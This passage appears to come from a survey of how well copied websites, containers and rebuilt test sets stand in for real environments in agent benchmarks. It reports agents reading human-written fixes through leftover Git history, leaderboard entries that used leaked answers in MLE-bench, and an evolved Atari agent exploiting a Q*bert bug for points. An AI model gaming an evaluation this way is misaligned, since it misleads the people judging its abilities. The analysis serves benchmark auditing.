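Layouts also stay fixed in all four examples. *TimeWarp* (2026) puts several versions of the same sites in containers so that evaluators can see how an agent handles a redesign.

Advertisements can also be missing because of which sites were chosen for copying. Hsu, Yam and colleagues (2026), who copied some of the data-heavy sites in *WebDS*, looked for reputable sources without advertisements to avoid unsafe images. Even if their copies are accurate, they represent an unusually clean part of the web.

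### How well the generated sites work

A generated site can look better than it works. People who checked the VeriEnv sites rated their appearance 4.7 out of 5 on average. Navigation and forms worked in every check, login in 95 percent, filters in 88 percent and search in 81 percent. Shopping tasks often need both search and filters, and if faults in the two were independent, both would work on about 71 percent of sites (0.81 × 0.88).

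The grading programs were a bigger problem. Reviewers judged them correct for 76 percent of tasks, so the programs could have given the wrong score on about one task in four, even on a perfect copy of the site.

*WebHarbor* reports similar faults in a pilot of 26 sites. Thirteen had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. The coding agents often overlooked these faults. Human reviewers then compared each site with its original and tried every task, usually in two or three rounds of one to two hours each. Even after this review, interactive maps and live price displays remained approximations or still images.

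### The same agents on copies and live sites

The best evidence of a copy's fidelity comes from running the same agents on the copy and the original. *WebHarbor* does this for the 15 sites of WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites. The last column of the table below is a calculation explained after the table.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Live score expected if outdated tasks were the only difference |
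|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 49.0% |

All four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points higher on the copies, and their ranking stayed the same. But the gaps between them changed a lot. Orchard-4B led GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites and by only 3.8 on the copies. If GPT-5.1 was cheaper, someone relying on the copies might reasonably have chosen it and ended up with an agent that scored much lower on the live sites.

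The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the copied sites are easier to use. *WebHarbor* reports that 22 percent of WebVoyager's tasks were outdated because the sites had changed. The last column shows 78 percent of each agent's score on the copy, which is what it would score on the live sites if every outdated task failed and nothing else differed. Three agents did better than this on the live sites, and GPT-5.1 came within 2.4 points of it. Outdated tasks could therefore account for nearly all of the difference, though some of them must still have been passable.

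The team also attributes the difference to access restrictions, but this is doubtful for at least one agent. Qwen3-VL-4B's live score of 52.6 percent also appears in the paper's main results, which exclude attempts invalidated by a CAPTCHA or similar barrier. A cleaner experiment would use only tasks that are still valid on both versions.

In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built copies of three online shops, using the real product data but replacing names and contact details. GPT-5 then tried matched tasks on each shop and its copy, attempting each task three times. It succeeded in 72.7 percent of runs on the real shops and 72.4 percent on the copies, and took about 13 steps in both.

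The averages match far better than the results for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Real shops | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Find a substitute | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Use a filter | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Complete a long shopping trip | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| Find the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Find the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% |

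Savadikar and colleagues suggest that filter and policy tasks are easier on the twins because the page code is cleaner and the policy pages are shorter. That would be a fidelity gap, but the evidence is weak. The policy percentages are all multiples of one ninth, which is consistent with one task on each of three shops, attempted three times each. If so, the 22-point difference in finding the returns policy is a difference of two runs out of nine.

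In 26.8 percent of matched runs, GPT-5 succeeded on one version of the shop and failed on the other. An agent can also get different results from two attempts on the same site. If every task had a 72.5 percent chance of success, two independent attempts would disagree about 40 percent of the time (2 × 0.725 × 0.275). If the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others, two attempts at the same task would never disagree. The observed rate lies between these extremes, so it could come from differences between the sites, from chance, or from both. Comparing the three attempts already made at each task on the real shop would show how much is chance.

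Shared grading rules may also have made the two averages more similar. About 40 percent of failures on each version occurred because the agent didn't visit a web address that the task required. An agent that ignores such an instruction will fail on both the real shop and its copy, however different the sites are.

An older experiment moved agents in the other direction, from a simulated shop to real ones. *WebShop* (2022) reports that agents trained in its simulated shop scored about as well on Amazon as they had in the simulation, and somewhat worse on eBay. The eBay scores were probably lower because eBay didn't allow some kinds of product found in the simulation, such as food, and because its search engine sometimes returned nothing for a long query. The missing products make some tasks impossible, but an agent could get around the failed searches by shortening its query. These agents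 mostly searched for a product and picked one, so their success is weak evidence about checkout, accounts or returns.

### Taking away the automatic login

Few experiments isolate the effect of a single missing feature, but *WebHarbor* reports one on logins. Four small models attempted the same 226 WebArena tasks twice, once after the test software had logged them in, and once when they had to log in themselves with a user name and password from the task description.

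| Model | Logged in automatically | Had to log in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | 26.1% | 21.2% |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 20.4% | 16.8% |
| WebHarbor-4B | 28.8% | 26.1% |

The login step lowered each model's success rate by 1.8 to 4.9 points, a loss of 9 to 19 percent of its successes. The models' ranking did not change. Results for individual sites were less stable. WebHarbor-4B fell from about seven successes to one on the 26 forum tasks, but its success rate on GitLab rose from 25.0 to 30.4 percent, an increase that is hard to explain except by chance.

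Weak agents would probably lose at least this much on the real web, since the test gave them the right password and didn't require a code from a phone. Stronger agents may lose almost nothing. The experiment shows that automatic login raises scores by an amount that differs between agents.

### Training on copies

If a copy were a poor imitation, agents trained on it should do badly on live sites. Two experiments found improvement instead.

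Chae and colleagues trained two small language models on VeriEnv's copied sites and tested them on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 13.2 to 20.5 percent and LLaMA-3.2-3B's from 11.4 to 24.6 percent. Training on ADP, an existing collection of agent data, raised LLaMA's score to 24.1 percent, so the copied sites had no clear advantage for that model. ADP slightly lowered Qwen's score.

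*WebHarbor* compares training on copies with training on live sites. Two agents started from the same model, OpenWebRL-4B-SFT, and learned by the same method, one on 704 live sites and the other on WebHarbor's copies. The agent trained on copies scored higher on both live WebVoyager tasks (81.2 percent against 74.1 percent) and Online-Mind2Web (70.4 percent against 67.0 percent). Its training did not include the WebVoyager sites, so it had not simply memorised them.

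The agent trained on live sites fell from 26.1 to 20.4 percent on WebArena, while the one trained on copies rose to 28.8 percent. A likely reason is the choice of practice tasks. About a third of WebHarbor's tasks require a login, and a similar share change stored data, for instance by making a booking. Such tasks are hard to practise safely on someone else's website.

The comparison has weaknesses. The live-site agent's WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web scores come from its developers' own report, so the two agents were probably tested on the sites on different dates. *WebHarbor* also trained only one model. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that copies are too artificial for agents to learn anything useful from them. It does not show that an agent would score the same on a copy as on the original, since an agent can learn a lot from an easy version of a task.

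### Lower scores from harder tasks and stricter grading

Some well-known drops in web-agent scores have been wrongly attributed to differences between copied and real websites. Browser Use, a program that lets language models operate a browser, reportedly succeeded on about 90 percent of tasks in WebVoyager and 30 percent in Online-Mind2Web. Both benchmarks use live sites, so copying cannot explain the difference.

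Xue and colleagues, who built Online-Mind2Web, offer better explanations for the drop. They wrote a simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer. On a sample of 100 tasks from each benchmark, it solved 51 percent of WebVoyager and 22 percent of Online-Mind2Web. Many WebVoyager tasks therefore required little use of the website they were supposed to test. In the main experiment, Xue and colleagues also told agents not to use Google, and had people grade every attempt because WebVoyager's automatic judge agreed poorly with people. The experiment combined harder tasks, a ban on Google and stricter grading, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

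OpenAI's Operator completed 61 percent of Online-Mind2Web tasks in 2025, the best result among six agents graded by humans. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 later evaluations, the best of which reached 42.3 percent using GPT-5 with an agent program called SeeAct. *WebHarbor* reports 57.7 percent for GPT-5 on the same benchmark, excluding invalid attempts. GPT-5's score can therefore differ by 15 points depending on the agent software, the test date and the treatment of blocked tasks.

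WebDS, a set of 870 data-analysis tasks by Hsu and colleagues, has both a live track and a containerised track for some of its sites. It reports agent scores only for the live track, so the two can't be compared directly. AgentOccam, the best open-source agent on WebArena at the time, scored 45.7 percent on WebArena and 4.8 percent on WebDS. This gap may not reflect the difference between a copy and the real web, because the scores come from different benchmarks.

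The details suggest that the tasks explain the drop in scores. WebDS includes the same copied shop and forum as WebArena, with new tasks, and AgentOccam completed only 2.2 percent of those in the e-commerce and forum category. A score can therefore fall sharply while much of the software stays the same. WebDS tasks may require an agent to find several data sets, clean them, calculate a correlation and write a report. People with data-science experience succeeded about 90 percent of the time, so the tasks were feasible. The best agent in the published results, Browser Use with GPT-5.1, reached 22.2 percent.

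The grading method can affect scores as much as moving from a live site to a copy. In the *WebHarbor* test set, checking programs passed GPT-6 Astra on 86.7 percent of tasks and GPT-4.1 on 26.4 percent, while an AI judge passed them on 95.4 and 37.9 percent. Comparing a copy graded by programs with a live site graded by an AI judge could show a gap of about ten points even if the sites were identical.

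### REAL's scores since launch

When Garg and colleagues launched the REAL benchmark in 2025, the best model using their standard agent software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, completed 41.07 percent of the 112 tasks. People given three minutes per task and no introduction to the sites completed 96.42 percent.

A later results table on a Stanford University web page about REAL puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 first with 74.7 percent. The table lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking twice, at 41.1 and 71.8 percent, and covers 233 items, more than double the original number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 34 points above the lower entry but only 2.9 points above the higher one. Most of the apparent improvement in the best models therefore seems to come from a change in the tasks, the agent software or the scoring.

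The table's leading models date from 2025, so its top score does not show what current agents can do. GPT-6 Astra's results on WebHarbor suggest that simple tasks on copied sites are now fairly easy for the strongest models.

### Problems with live sites

Testing on the original website avoids differences in pages and functions, but makes the test much harder to control. Tasks also expire quickly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web about two years after the collection appeared and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. At a constant rate, that would be 27 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 12 percent of sampled Mind2Web tasks expired within one year. The rates differ partly because the 47 percent includes tasks that are still possible after a redesign, even though the recorded clicks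 no longer work.

Small changes to a live site can also make grading inaccurate. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses WebArena's copied websites because its tasks require collecting a lot of information, and product listings and review counts on live sites change frequently. If a task asks for the total number of reviews for 30 products, one new review makes the stored answer wrong. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that such changes make it hard to check automatically whether an agent succeeded.

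Xue and colleagues plan to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years would come from partly different tasks, so older agents would have to be run again for a fair comparison.

Sites also block automated visitors. Xue and colleagues removed tasks on sites with strong bot protection when they assembled Online-Mind2Web, but by late 2026 the *WebHarbor* team found that bot detection blocked about 38 percent of the remaining tasks in its experiments. The sites may have tightened their defences, or the team's computers may have looked more suspicious to them.

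Evaluators must decide whether to count blocked tasks as failures. Suppose an agent is blocked on 38 percent of tasks and completes 60 percent of the rest. It scores 60 percent if the evaluator ignores the blocked tasks and 37 percent (0.62 × 0.60) if they count as failures. The higher score measures how well the agent uses sites it can access, while the lower one is closer to the success rate its owner would see, provided the agent meets the same blocks on the owner's computer.

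Actions on a live site have real consequences. A test booking, for example, may take a room from a real customer. *ClawBench* (2026) nevertheless tests everyday tasks on live platforms, which makes its results less repeatable but keeps the complexity of real sites. Other live-site evaluations mostly ask agents to find information. In a comparison of three agents on Online-Mind2Web, *WebHarbor* found that only 139 of 300 tasks were valid for all three, and 128 of those were requests for information.

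A live benchmark uses real sites, but it can be less representative than a copy because its tasks leave out much of what people would want an agent to do, including buying things, cancelling orders and changing account settings.

### Desktop computers and the OSWorld repairs

Desktop tests can avoid many of these problems because the evaluator can install the original software. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, runs agents in virtual machines, which are simulated computers with a complete operating system and ordinary programs such as LibreOffice. For each task, a script prepares the files, the agent works with the mouse and keyboard, and another script checks the result. The evaluator can then restore the machine to its starting state.

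A spreadsheet program in OSWorld behaves like the same version on a real user's computer. The differences are mainly in the rest of the machine. OSWorld's machine has tidy files and a standard configuration, whereas a real user's computer may have years of clutter, unusual settings and notifications from other programs.

OSWorld was never fully self-contained, because some of its tasks open live websites. Some of those tasks broke when sites changed their pages or began to block automated browsers. In 2025, OSWorld's maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. They updated tasks that website changes had made outdated, rewrote unclear instructions and corrected checking scripts that rejected valid solutions.

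Updating a broken web task makes it possible to complete again, and loosening a checking script gives credit for correct work that the script used to reject. Either repair can raise an agent's score without any change in the agent, so a result from the original OSWorld should not serve as the baseline for one from OSWorld-Verified.

### Adding pop-ups and delays to copies

Yuan and colleagues argue that clean copies of websites, such as WebArena, make agents look more robust than they are. WebForge generates test sites that include some of the missing disturbances. One AI agent plans a task, a second builds the site, a third improves it and adds the disturbances, and a fourth tries to solve the task in a browser.

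One example is a site for booking a wedding venue. A cookie notice appears one second after the page loads. After a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds, a pop-up offering a discount on a private tour covers the page, and the agent has to close it before continuing. Neither message returns once dismissed. Other disturbances include simulated network delays.

The pipeline also removes some difficulties. The first version of the wedding site showed a built-in browser warning box when someone left a field empty. These boxes can freeze the software that controls an agent's browser, so WebForge replaced them with red text on the page. More agents can solve the task as a result, but a real site might still use the boxes.

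WebForge's final check keeps a task only if its checking agent can complete it within 50 steps with the pop-ups in place. The check rejected 326 of 1,260 generated tasks. Many probably had ordinary faults, but the check would also have rejected any task whose disturbances defeated the agent. The benchmark therefore contains only disturbances that at least one agent could handle.

No published test shows that these additions make WebForge better at predicting performance on live sites. Yuan and colleagues ran the pipeline without the agent that adds disturbances, but they measured how many tasks passed the final check, not how other agents scored. The removed agent also repairs broken links and missing pages, so the experiment couldn't have isolated the effect of the pop-ups.

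Yuan and colleagues cite another benchmark as evidence that WebForge scores carry over to the web. That benchmark, with 100 hard browsing tasks, ranks Gemini 3 Pro above Claude 4.5 Sonnet and both above GPT-5. WebForge gives the same order for the first two, at 75.9 and 69.9 percent. But WebForge tested GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5, so only two models are in both lists, and two unrelated tests would put those two in the same order half the time. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally studied the correlation.

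A direct test would run several agents on the same generated sites with the disturbances on and off, and then on comparable live sites. The disturbances would be worth keeping if they brought the agents' scores or ranking closer to the live results. *StressWeb* (2026) also adds controlled disturbances to simulated sites, but only to find out where agents become unreliable, which requires comparing only the clean and disturbed copies. A claim about the live web would also require runs on live sites, and the pop-ups in the copies would have to be about as frequent and as hard to close as those on real sites.

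## Software sandboxes and rebuilt test sets

Coding benchmarks also run real software, but they usually give the agent a command line inside a container instead of a graphical interface. The original environment is a developer's computer at the moment someone had a bug to fix or a program to compile. Nobody kept a full record of that computer, so benchmark builders have to reconstruct it.

### What a container fixes and what it leaves open

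Terminal-Bench is a widely used set of command-line tasks. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Docker creates a container from an image, a saved set of files and programs. The agent works in the container until it finishes or runs out of time, and then the test script checks the result. Each task also has a reference solution, which the maintainers run to confirm that the task is possible.

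A container image fixes the files, but the memory, processor cores and network come from the host machine. A program that compiles code in parallel often starts one job for every core it detects. If it can detect all of the host's cores but the container has only a little memory, the jobs run out of memory and a correct command fails. This happened in caffe-cifar-10, a Terminal-Bench task, until the AI company Z.ai limited the number of visible cores.

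Containers can also lack programs that most developers have. Z.ai had to install procps, a standard package of Linux tools, because Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code crashed without it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that environment repairs like this one raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 percent.

### The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. Before release, its developers reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and tried to cheat the graders. Users still filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks within months of the release.

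Buchanan and colleagues then audited the whole set. For each task, one language-model agent gathered evidence, such as records of earlier runs. Another named a fault and proposed a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the proposal. Maintainers had to make the final decisions because the agents were not accurate enough to make them alone. The published precision and recall imply that the agents flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were among the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired.

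Some of those 28 tasks had more than one fault. In 16, the instructions did not match the grader. Twelve had drifted, meaning something they depended on had changed since release. Eight had an unsuitable environment, mostly too little memory or time. Drift or the environment therefore affected 20 tasks, while the other eight had faults only in the instructions or grader.

The table below groups the published pass rates, averaged over all agents, by type of fault:

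| Fault | Tasks | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or grader only | 8 | 31.0% | 57.3% |
| Instructions or grader, and environment | 4 | 17.5% | 46.5% |
| Instructions or grader, and drift | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% |
| Environment only | 4 | 35.8% | 40.8% |
| Drift only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from tasks whose instructions had not matched their graders. Pass rates on five tasks rose from 15 percent or less to more than 50 percent, which Buchanan and colleagues attribute to graders that had rejected valid solutions. That explanation is less certain for two of the five, caffe-cifar-10 and torch-tensor-parallelism, because the team also gave both more memory.

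In overfull-hbox, a broken build left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it passed outputs it should have rejected. Fixing this lowered the pass rate from 53.3 to 36.7 percent.

These changes raised scores on the whole benchmark by about four points on average. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes for version 2.1. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs, probably because 19 of the repaired tasks were hard ones they could rarely solve anyway.

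The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. If d is the number of places an agent moves and there are no ties, the formula for n agents is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. The largest move was three places. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was therefore good enough to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to choose between agents with adjacent ranks.

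### Dependency drift

Drift can break a task even when nobody edits it. Version 1.0 of Terminal-Bench asked agents to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next, according to the version 2.0 release announcement (Terminal-Bench, 2025). Version 2.0 included prebuilt images that froze the installed software. Agents still had internet access, however, so the packages or web pages they fetched during a task could change.

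Drift can also cause graders to mark correct answers wrong. SciCode is a benchmark of scientific programming problems whose graders compare a program's output with stored values. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports that in five subproblems, the same reference code produced different values in a modern software environment. After the auditors updated the stored values to match the new output, all four models in the comparison went from failing to passing on four of the five subproblems.

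Running the reference solution regularly is the most reliable way to detect drift. Inexpensive language models that reviewed the Terminal-Bench tasks agreed poorly about which ones had drifted, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the reference solution tests only one way to solve the task. If a package that it doesn't use disappears, the check still passes, even though the task is now harder for an agent that planned to use that package.

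Buchanan and colleagues list the reference solution, which agents never see, as the only part that needed repair in five of the eight drift-only tasks. A fixed script fails when its download link stops working, but an agent can look for another source. This may be why repairing drift raised the average score so little.

Freezing every dependency makes results repeatable, but the copy then gradually falls behind the computers that developers use.

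### Memory, processors and time

The contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set each task's limits on time, memory and processor cores from their own resource use, and some limits were too tight. The team raised those limits in version 2.1 so that the reference solution and the grader had at least 1.5 times what they needed. An agent may need more than this because it may try several approaches before it finds one that works.

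Even in version 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts ended because time ran out. The share was 68 percent in Claude Code and 18 percent in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two ran different models. Buchanan and colleagues tested the effect of the time limits by giving agents up to 32 times as long. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex software than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own agent software, mainly because Terminus-2 was slower. The extra time closed that gap, and for GPT-5.4 mini it reduced the gap from 30 points to five.

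A developer's computer doesn't shut down after a fixed number of minutes, so the cut-off is a feature of the copy.

The Terminal-Bench team chose limits differently for version 4.0. It says it ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then picked settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. That model used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

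The longer limit makes a score better evidence of whether an agent can do the work at all. It also hides large differences in running time and token count, so evaluations should report both with the score.

### Version numbers that say what to rerun

The same update repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy to separate the latest models, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Because these changes affected what agents faced, the team called the result 4.0 instead of 3.1. Its version numbers have three parts, each tied to an instruction for people who hold older results:

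| Part that changes | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, prompts, data, tools or resources | Run the agents again |
| Second | The grader | Grade the saved results again |
| Third | Documentation, the reference solution or the pinning of a dependency | Keep them |

Version 2.1 should have been 3.0 under this rule, because it changed instructions and memory limits. The rule is a clear improvement on Gym's practice, which sometimes kept an environment's name the same when the task changed.

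The rule's weak point is dependency pinning. If a package changes in March and the maintainers pin the new version in May, agents tested in February and April faced different tasks, but the rule allows both results to stand. Keeping old results is safe only if the pinned version is the one the earlier agents used.

### SWE-bench: unreliable tests and fixes from the future

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from bug reports and feature requests that 12 open-source Python projects later resolved. For each problem, the agent gets a copy of the project's code as it was before the fix. The agent edits this copy, and the grader runs tests that should now pass, along with older tests that should still pass.

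Some SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version, so an agent could fix the bug correctly and still fail the task, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The review also screened out vague instructions and overly specific tests, and OpenAI gives no separate count of the set-up faults.

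Other containers held files that they should not have. Developers usually manage code with Git, which stores a project's whole history. Restoring an old version of the code doesn't delete the later ones, so the container can still include the human-written fix, which the developer who faced the original bug didn't have. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this leak in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and points out that it differs from memorisation because a model that never saw the solution in training can still read it during the test with an ordinary Git command.

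*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured how access to later project history affected scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages other than Python. The code that built the benchmark's containers had removed this history for Python projects but not for the rest. Eight models attempted the same 300 problems before and after the remaining history was removed, and none scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points (24 problems), Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

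A loss of two points could easily be chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs of the same agent. But eight models would rarely all fail to improve if the clean-up had no effect, so the fact that none improved is better evidence of an effect than most of the individual losses.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found larger score drops on SWE-bench Pro. When it removed the later history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Cursor made both changes at the same time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

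Cursor also judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes. Those successes made up about 55 percentage points of its score, but sealing the container lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently have solved most of those problems without the leak, so counting how often an agent looks up an answer greatly overstates how many points it gains by doing so.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, mainly because of faulty tests and memorised solutions. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Those 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of Pro's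 tasks are broken, based on two separate reviews that found 200 and 249 faulty tasks out of 731.

The main faults in Pro were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading prompts and tests that checked too little. Models can still pass some broken tasks, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. The best reported score was 80.3 percent, so if 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

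Some evaluators have stopped using SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that combines three benchmarks, including the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1, and uses no version of SWE-bench.

### MLE-bench: new test sets, old medals

On Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, contestants train a model on data with known answers and submit predictions for a test set whose answers are private. Most of those answers stay private after the contest ends, so *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt 75 contests with new test sets taken from the public training data. It compared each agent's score with the old leaderboard and awarded the medal that a contestant with that score would have won. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10 percent.

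MLE-bench usually took a tenth of the original training data as its new test set. For a contest on New York taxi fares, a tenth would have been 5.5 million rides, so it kept the original test set's size of 9,914. For one on clothing purchases, it used the last seven days of the training data, because the original contest had asked for predictions about the following week. In a few contests, Kaggle or the organisers had released the answers, so MLE-bench could use the original test set.

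Chan and colleagues checked that Kaggle's example submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets, and that "sample and gold submissions" gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. The example submission is a weak check because it is often a placeholder that makes the same prediction for every item. Similar scores therefore suggest that the answers have a similar distribution, but don't show that a well-trained model would score equally well on both sets.

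Small samples add to the problem. The kidney image contest had eight training images and about ten test images. MLE-bench moves three of the eight into the test set and leaves five for training, so one unusual image can decide the result.

Kaggle's own contests show how much a score can depend on the choice of test data. Kaggle splits its test set into a public part, which contestants can check their scores against, and a private part, which decides the medals. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that scores on the two differ on average by about 5 to 10 percent of the public leaderboard's range. Some of this difference comes from contestants tuning their models to the public part. A harder private set affects every Kaggle contestant, so the ranking can stay the same. In MLE-bench, only the agent is scored on the new test set, and its score is compared with medal thresholds from the original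 one.

A small change in test set difficulty matters most when leaderboard scores are close together. OpenAI, which maintains MLE-bench, lists three contests in which the top score and the median are very close. In these contests, a slightly easier test set could move an agent from an average result to a medal.

MLE-bench agents also work under different conditions from Kaggle contestants. Contestants often have weeks or months and can usually make up to five scored submissions a day. Agents have 24 hours and get feedback only on whether a submission's format is valid, but they can use methods invented after the contest. The short time and limited feedback make medals harder to win, while the newer methods make them easier, and nobody has measured the combined effect.

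### Leaked answers and missing data

Later users found more serious faults in the rebuilt data. OpenAI's list of known issues covers 11 contests. In four of them, the agent has access to files or fields that give away the answers. The kidney contest, for example, included the outlines the agent was supposed to draw. In a speech-recognition contest, the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data, which probably makes the test easier.

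At least one fault in MLE-bench makes a task harder. A Kaggle chemistry contest asks for a property of pairs of atoms in a molecule, and Kaggle supplied the three-dimensional structure of every molecule. MLE-bench left out the structures of the test molecules, so agents had to predict the property without the most useful data.

OpenAI has postponed repairs until a second version so that existing leaderboard results remain comparable. Until then, the leaderboard marks agents whose developers say they used leaked answers. The top entry in early 2026, Disarray, has this mark and won medals in 77.8 percent of contests, while the best unmarked entries won them in 61.3 percent. If only the four listed contests leak, leakage can account for at most 5.3 percentage points (4 of the 75 contests) of Disarray's 16.5-point lead.

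The preparation scripts still had these faults in autumn 2026. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, repaired the chemistry contest and three of the leaking contests for their own comparison of agents. They changed only the files that agents receive, not the test sets or answers. Scores on the repaired contests are fairer but not directly comparable with the public leaderboard.

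Medals also discard a lot of information. Of the 17 MLE-bench tasks used in *MLE-World* (2026), 12 never produced a gold medal. More than half of the golds came from a single contest with 50 teams, where fifth place earned gold. *MLE-World* therefore relies mainly on the percentage of human entries that a submission beats. This measure captures progress below the medal thresholds and is less sensitive to small shifts in score, but it still compares results on a new test set with a leaderboard from the old one.

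## Agents that exploit or recognise a copy

A learning algorithm plays far more games than any person and repeats whatever earns points, so a fault that ordinary players never encounter can still determine its benchmark score. Language models raise a different problem because they can often recognise a test, and may then behave differently from how they would in the original environment.

### How search finds rare faults

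Suppose one game in 100,000 triggers a bug by chance. A person who plays ten games a day would need about 27 years, on average, to see it once. An algorithm that plays 800,000 games would see it about eight times. If triggering the bug earns points, training reinforces the behaviour that led to it, so the bug occurs more often as training continues.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained Atari agents with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that improves a policy by random variation and selection. Their policy was a neural network with 1.7 million adjustable numbers, θ. Each round of training had four steps:

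1. Make 798 copies of the network and add different random noise, σεᵢ, to each.
2. Let every copy play one game.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the noise from the best 50.
4. Move the network by a weighted average of that noise: θ ← θ + σ Σ wⱼεⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(j) for the copy in place j.

The first-place copy gets about 8 percent of the total weight, and the fiftieth-place copy gets 0.02 percent. Weight depends only on rank, so a copy that wins a round with a million points has no more influence than one that wins by a single point. But a copy that triggers a very valuable bug will almost always come first, and so will any later copy that triggers it again. A thousand rounds take about 800,000 games.

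### The Q*bert bug

In Q*bert, the player must change the colour of every cube in the pyramid while avoiding enemies. One trained network completed the first level and then kept hopping, apparently at random. The game should have moved on to the second level, but the cubes blinked and the points kept coming until the time limit, for a total of nearly a million. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, put the previous best score at about 24,000. They add that the game's counter only goes up to 99,999 and so must have rolled over many times.

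Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on the game for the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors, and tested each in 30 games with random no-op starts. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The first average is not typical of that network's games. The network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of its 30 games and scored low in all 22, so a median would have hidden the bug. Scores of about 10,000 in each of those games and about 960,000 in each of the other eight would produce the reported average. The standard deviation, 433,050, was larger than the average, which is a good reason to look at individual games.

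The researchers discovered what was happening by watching the network play, but they didn't know the cause. They also saw a second trick, in which the player jumps off the pyramid to lure a nearby enemy into following. They report that the player loses a life but earns enough points to gain another. Lehman and colleagues, however, write that the game never counts the lost life, and that this bug was already known.

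The fault behind the million points could have been in the emulator, the Atari 2600 version of the game, or the arcade original. Several users of the AtariAge forum suspected the emulator, an old version of Stella. But in *qbert infinite points*, a thread started by mckafka99 in March 2018, one player reported reproducing the bug on a console and posted a video. The player followed the network's route, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved. Another player remembered triggering it by accident by tugging the joystick during the end-of-level bonus. In *ai beats qbert in all new way*, a thread started by LS650, a third reported seeing it once on real hardware.

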